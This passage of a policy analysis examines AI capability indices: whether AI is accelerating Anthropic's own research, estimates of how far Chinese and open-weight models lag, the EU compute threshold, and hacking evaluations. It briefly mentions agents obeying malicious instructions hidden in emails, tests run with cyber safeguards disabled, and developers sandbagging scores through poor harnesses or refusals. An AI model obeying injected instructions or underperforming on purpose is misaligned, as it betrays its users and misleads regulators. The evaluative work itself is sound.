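where L is how many times faster staff work and K is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research speeds up by a factor of about 2.15.

The second step allows for progress that doesn't come from research. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress is then

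(2/3) × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

times as fast. That is uncomfortably close to Anthropic's threshold, and staff would need to be only about 5.3 times as fast to reach it.

The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice decides the answer.

| Exponent for staff speed | Overall progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speed needed to double progress |
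|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

By the same formula, Anthropic's claim that a doubling would take a roughly 40-fold gain implies an exponent of about 0.25, just below this range. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in the assumption about how much research depends on computing power. With an exponent of 0.7, Anthropic would already have crossed its threshold if its staff really were four times as fast.

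Redwood Research thinks that is very unlikely. It guesses, with low confidence, that AI was as useful to Anthropic as making all its staff work about 1.55 times as fast, which by the formula would speed up progress by only about 18%. The survey's question matters a great deal because a person who would take four times as long to do last week's tasks without AI is not necessarily four times as productive with it. They may have chosen some of those tasks only because AI made them easy.

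In its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses and warned that quick answers to such a question may be unreliable. The fourfold figure is therefore weak evidence for either side. Redwood Research suggests that an outside organization should survey AI companies' staff, using a precise definition of productivity. Such a survey would test whether AI is speeding up research more directly than any index of finished models.

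### A step or a steeper slope?

Mythos Preview could have been the start of faster progress, or it could have been a single jump after which progress continued at the old pace. The slope test can't distinguish the two until later models have been scored, because both make the last part of the line steeper.

The table shows AECI scores from Anthropic's next system cards. The company refits the whole index each time, so older scores shift slightly. The "old trend" line runs through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and rises by about 13.6 points a year.

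| Model | AECI (95% interval) | Position against the old trend | Treatment in the slope test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 (156.2–162.8) | About 5.8 points above | Included as a new record |
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | About 1 point above, within the margin of error | Left out because it set no record |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | On trend | Left out because it set no record |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | Above, by about as much as Mythos Preview | Counted as a new record, but with no new ratio in the text |
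| Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | Above | Left out, despite the highest score so far |

The first two models after Mythos Preview pointed to a single jump. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the line and attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its greater size. This is plausible, since a company can move to a larger class of model without speeding up its research. But Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview, so it could hardly have benefited from any help Mythos Preview gave researchers. The evidence from Opus 4.8 is also thin, because Anthropic based that model's score on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches.

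Mythos 5 was a better test because it was in the same class as Mythos Preview and came two months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 argues that if AI had begun to accelerate its own development, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend than Mythos Preview was. Instead, it was about the same distance above it. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview, close to the 2.3-point gain that the old trend predicts for that period.

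However, the period was too short to show much. At double the old pace, Mythos 5 would have gained about 4.7 points instead of 2.4, and the margin of error on its score was about 4 points in each direction. The result fits a single jump but doesn't rule out a doubling of the pace.

The comparison also changed the baseline. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as on trend because it lies on the old trend line shifted up by the Mythos Preview jump. Shifting the line is reasonable for one jump, but if Anthropic did it after every jump, a series of jumps could double the pace of progress without any model appearing off trend.

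METR provided an outside check by testing Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did somewhat better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and METR judged it roughly on trend. METR also thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities, and METR relied partly on information from Anthropic.

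Opus 5 made the single-jump explanation less convincing. It belongs to the smaller Opus class, so it should have returned to the trend line if the Mythos models were above it only because of their size. Instead, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5. Methods or data from the Mythos models may have helped Anthropic train it, or progress may have sped up. Anthropic did not think the slope had changed again but called the picture "not conclusive".

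Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope test as a non-record model because its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. This was a judgement call, since the test's stated rule is to use models that advance the record, and Opus 5 nominally did. Including it would probably not have changed the conclusion, because the gain was only 0.8 points.

The company also described its private evidence slightly less confidently. For Mythos 5, it said AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of progress, but for Opus 5 it said only "short of". It publishes little of the data behind these statements, so outsiders can't tell whether the change in wording reflects a change in the evidence.

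More recent scores on Epoch AI's public index show how much one model can still affect the estimated rate of progress. Between 9 June and 23 October 2026, the record rose from 162 to 169, a rate of about 19 points a year. That is only 1.3 times the long-run trend of 14. Seventeen days later, on 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which raised the rate since June to about 29 points a year, or twice the trend. Scores from several more models are needed to confirm the faster rate.

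### Does a jump in one field show up in a general score?

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its hacking skills. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

On Anthropic's general index, the AECI, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend line, or about five months ahead at the old rate, so the jump appeared in both indices. Because Anthropic doesn't list the internal benchmarks in the AECI, this doesn't show that hacking skill drove the general score or that every ability improved equally. If many of those benchmarks test programming or security, the two results aren't fully independent evidence.

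A general index with few security tests could easily have missed the jump. Of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, only one, Cybench, tests hacking. If the index were a simple average and a model were seven months ahead on only that benchmark, its overall score would be less than a week ahead. The index would have shown an even smaller lead here, because Cybench was saturated. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic gave it, in all ten attempts.

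Saturation also explains some of the early disagreement about Mythos Preview. Many of the first comparisons with GPT-5.5 used security benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, and some used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The difference became clear when newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out.

Even the cyber index covers only part of the field, mostly how well models turn a known software weakness into a working attack. When Epoch AI built it, there was no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code. Reports of serious weaknesses from 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them. With the same funding, earlier models might have found many of these weaknesses. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos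 Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

The same problem applies to the feedback loop that worries Anthropic. A model could become much better at AI research while a general index rose only slightly, so an index made only of AI research tasks would be more sensitive to such a gain. But it is difficult to find tasks that are hard enough. Opus 5 beat the best human performance on all but two of the research tasks that Anthropic once used to rule out acceleration.

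## What can governments decide on the basis of a combined score?

Governments have started to calculate combined scores themselves. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading US models. Officials could use such a figure to decide which models to test first, which to buy, how quickly to prepare for new dangers, or whether to restrict a release, though it suits some of these decisions much better than others.

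### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI uses item response theory, as the ECI does, but fits it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. The chance that a model completes a task is

P = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. Every task has the same slope, so the method can't allow for tasks that separate strong and weak models unusually well. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

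The data came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and maths. Each domain has the same weight, and the benchmarks in a domain share its weight equally. Without this rule, the benchmarks with the most problems would dominate. For example, CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified, which has 489 problems, would count about 16 times as much as one of its maths benchmarks, which has 30.

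On CAISI's published scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of completing a task. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

10^((1260 − 800)/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14.

The effect on the success rate depends on how hard the task is.

| DeepSeek's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
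|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 97% | 99.8% |

Average benchmark scores show a smaller gap than this because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose DeepSeek has a 95% chance of completing each task in one half of a benchmark and a 5% chance on each task in the other half, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds of success on every task, GPT-5.5 would complete nearly all of the first half and about 42% of the second, for an average of 71%. The odds calculated from these averages would be only about 2.5 times as high for GPT-5.5 as for DeepSeek.

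DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The US frontier had therefore gained roughly 460 points in eight months, or more than 50 a month. The margin of error on DeepSeek's score, 28 points either way, equals only about half a month of progress at that rate, and it matters far less than the choice of tests.

### Level in maths, far behind in hacking

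CAISI published results for nine of the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model from February 2026.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
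| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths benchmarks and almost matched GPT-5.5. In cyber it was 39 points behind GPT-5.5, although CAISI ran only some of the cyber tasks on DeepSeek and used its statistical model to estimate the results for the rest.

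A simple average of the percentages, which is not the method CAISI uses, shows how much the weights matter. GPT-5.5 leads by 20 points if the five domains are weighted equally, but by 14 if the nine benchmarks are, because maths has three benchmarks and cyber has one. An agency interested only in maths and science would find a lead of about 4 points, and would put DeepSeek slightly ahead of Opus 4.6.

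Equal weights also don't give the domains equal influence on CAISI's score. In this kind of statistical model, the information that a task provides about a test-taker is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That is 0.25 for a task with even odds, but only 0.04 for one that the test-taker completes 96% of the time. The maths problems therefore have much less influence on the strongest models' scores than the cyber, coding and reasoning tasks. This is statistically sensible, but it makes the overall result depend more on the domains where DeepSeek was weakest, and a harder maths test might have revealed a gap in maths too.

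### Does it matter who picks the benchmarks?

CAISI also compared the models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report. On those, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek claimed less in its report, putting the model about three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Estimates of the model's lag therefore ranged from two to eight months, depending on who chose the tests and who interpreted the results.

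CAISI says it committed to its suite before seeing the results, which rules out dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well. But it could still have chosen domains that were unfavourable to DeepSeek from the start. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had already shown in September 2025 that earlier DeepSeek models were furthest behind in software engineering and cyber. A security agency has good reasons to test those domains, but a dated public list of benchmarks would let outsiders check that CAISI chose them in advance.

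CAISI's role is another reason to want such checks. Its duties include evaluating Chinese models and helping to secure American leadership in AI. When it published the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made it clear that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the scores wrong, but CAISI both wrote and ran PortBench, and outsiders can't see the benchmark's tasks.

Private tests protect against contamination. DeepSeek was 33 or 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on the two held-out benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but only 7 points behind on the public SWE-bench Verified. This difference doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions, because OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same pattern, with 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. PortBench may just be harder for models at this level.

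Other objections concern how CAISI runs its tests. In the discussion of *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, a commenter noted that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 results are lower than the official ones. Opus 4.6 got 63% from CAISI and about 69% officially, and GPT-5.5 got 79% and 85%. The reply was that different test conditions make it hard to combine the two sets of results. CAISI says it averages the tasks differently. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.6 by about 16 points in both sets, so the discrepancy hardly affects CAISI's own ranking, though it matters to people who combine CAISI's scores with others.

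CAISI also gives every model the same harness and the same token budget. This is fair in one sense, but DeepSeek charges much less per token than the leading US companies, so an equal budget in dollars would have let its models use more tokens.

### A separate score for hacking

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gave another Chinese open-weight model separate scores for overall capability and cyber. GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It was therefore closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, whereas DeepSeek had been weakest in cyber.

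Even the cyber score combines different skills. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on it, against 41% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on the CTF-Archive hacking puzzles, 71% to 66%. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench and 39% on CTF-Archive.

CAISI had changed its suite, so the overall lags of eight and six months don't show that Chinese models were catching up. The July score used 15 benchmarks, and none of the 15 that CAISI describes tests abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's worst domains. Removing that domain from the simple average above would cut GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek from 20 points to 17. CAISI's May chart had suggested the opposite trend, and *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) described the gap as "becoming wider over time".

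Later in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed that general and cyber results can diverge widely. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Kimi K3 also came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then tested Kimi K3's hacking skills together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included ExploitBench. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Aspen Digital notes that it was still better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Someone who knew only Kimi K3's general rank would have greatly overestimated the immediate danger.

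### Why estimates of the lag range from two months to ten

CAISI compares countries, while most other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. These comparisons differ because some US models are open-weight, such as Amazon's Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) places Ergo about three months behind the best Chinese open-weight model on the scale it uses.

The estimated lag between open-weight models and the leading models can depend on how "caught up" is defined, even when the data stay the same. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch AI counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. The average lag was four months under this definition and six months when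 the open model's ECI had to be strictly higher.

Dividing the average gap in the same data, 8 ECI points, by the long-run rate of 14 points a year gives an even longer lag of about seven months. Epoch AI compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. CAISI used the same two models to put DeepSeek eight months behind, so the headlines of "four months" and "eight months" describe gaps of nearly the same size.

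Raschka measured how far individual open models lagged behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured on release day will therefore be shorter than an average over several months.

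UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and, UK AISI thinks, would take an expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on it than a model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and a model may fail them through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

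Three more estimates use other measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is based on METR's time horizons. *How far behind are open models?* compares private benchmarks with public ones. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) updated the cyber comparison.

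| Source | Models | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five domains | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights released November 2026 | Simulated networks | About 5 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
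| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 at release, 3 by December |
| Mozilla | Best open models | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best open models | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best open models | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The four-month difference between private and public benchmarks is as large as any difference between domains in the table. This fits Epoch AI's suspicion that open-weight developers train more aggressively for public benchmarks. The market for training material may also help these developers catch up on widely used tests. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the leading US companies pay enormous sums for new training environments, and the companies that follow them later buy the same ones at a steep discount.

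The most convincing agreement is between CAISI and UK AISI, which used different tasks and both found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. For general capability, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates a lag of four to eight months. All these estimates leave out models that companies haven't released, so the lag behind the best private models is probably longer.

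### Why the EU counts computing power

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Although this definition is about capability, the Act's main test is training compute rather than a capability index. If a developer uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model has systemic risk, and the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission.

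The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold based on seven criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, only one of which covers benchmarks and other evaluations. That criterion includes how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how easily it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The other criteria include the model's size, its data, its training compute and its number of users. The annex doesn't name any benchmarks or set a passing score.

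A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but considers it the most suitable approach for now.

Epoch AI's estimate is imperfect, partly because the compute figures behind it are also estimates. Those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

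| Model | Released | Training compute | Above 10^25? | ECI in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Yes | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | No | 146 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Yes | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | 148 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | 150 |

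Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute. It might still exceed the legal threshold, because the Act also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. But as algorithms improve, a fixed threshold will miss more and more models that are better than those it was designed to cover. A lower threshold would also cover many weak models.

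Compute has practical advantages over an index. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so regulators can get involved before the model exists, whereas an index requires a finished model and several benchmark results. Compute also never saturates, and a model's compute figure doesn't change when someone adds a new test.

A legal threshold on an index would also give developers just above it a reason to seek lower scores, whereas leaderboards encourage high ones. They could lower a model's score by using a poor harness or letting the model refuse questions. Many cases would also be too close to the threshold to decide reliably. In May, GPT-5.5 had an ECI of 158.2, with an error range of 155.4 to 165.8. A threshold of 160 would have exempted it, though the data were compatible with a score well above that.

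It makes sense to keep compute as the automatic trigger and use an index as a second filter. The Commission could use the index to spot efficient models like Kimi K2.5 and then examine them under Annex XIII. The Act allows the Commission to adjust the threshold and add benchmarks without a new law.

### Which decisions can a general score support?

A general score is best used to decide which models to test first. If an index flags a harmless model, the government wastes some testing time. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so the index shouldn't be the only filter. A small model built to design proteins or find software flaws could have a low general score, or too few benchmark results to get one. Annex XIII partly addresses this problem because it also includes the type of input and output, such as biological sequences, among its criteria.

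General scores also work for broad comparisons, such as whether a country's models are roughly months or years behind. All the estimates above indicate a lag of months. They can't show that the lag has shrunk from eight months to six unless both figures are based on the same tests and the same definition of the lag. Measuring a lag also doesn't identify its cause, so the measurement alone can't show whether a policy such as limiting chip exports is working.

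Governments can use a general score to shortlist models to buy, but the score leaves out security. CAISI's tests of agent hijacking measure whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. In 2025, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading US models to obey such instructions. In July 2026, none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. A government department that lets AI read its email needs to know how well the model resists these attacks, and it could not learn this from either model's capability score.

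To prepare for a particular danger, a government needs to know how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in the skills that create it. UK AISI treats the lag in cyber skills as time for defenders to prepare, since nobody can recall an open-weight model or enforce its safeguards. An official who used the general lag instead could expect the danger too late or too early. CAISI put GLM-5.2's general lag at six months and its cyber lag at four, so the official would have expected the danger two months too late. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag at about two months when the weights came out, but the model matched the hacking skills of a closed model from about five months earlier, so the official would have expected the danger too early.

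Developers can also change one capability without changing the rest. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. A general index would barely change as a result, although a regulator might want to require and check this kind of precaution.

A general score is least suitable for deciding whether to restrict a release. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a better method. The evaluator measures a model's success rate at each level of difficulty for one skill, then finds the level at which that rate falls to a chosen threshold. With a 10% threshold, a model that succeeds 90%, 60%, 25% and 8% of the time at levels 1 to 4 has a level just under 4. Separately, experts work out which combinations of skills would make a particular attack possible. A model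 is dangerous if it meets all the requirements of at least one combination.

Suppose an attack on a company network requires level 3 in exploiting software flaws and level 2 in moving between computers.

| Model | Phishing | Exploiting flaws | Moving between computers | Average | Can carry out the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | No |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Model A has the higher average but gets stuck on the first computer. An average lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, while a real attack may fail at its weakest step. No single choice of weights fixes this for all attacks, because different attacks need different combinations of skills.

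The budget for such a test should reflect what an attacker could afford. A full run on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help if DeepSeek's failures are partly due to chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

Tests of a specific danger can also give much clearer answers than an index. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated network with stronger defences and no planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what they could do if someone stole them or got around the safeguards. To decide whether the public should have access,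 a government would also need to repeat the test with the safeguards on.
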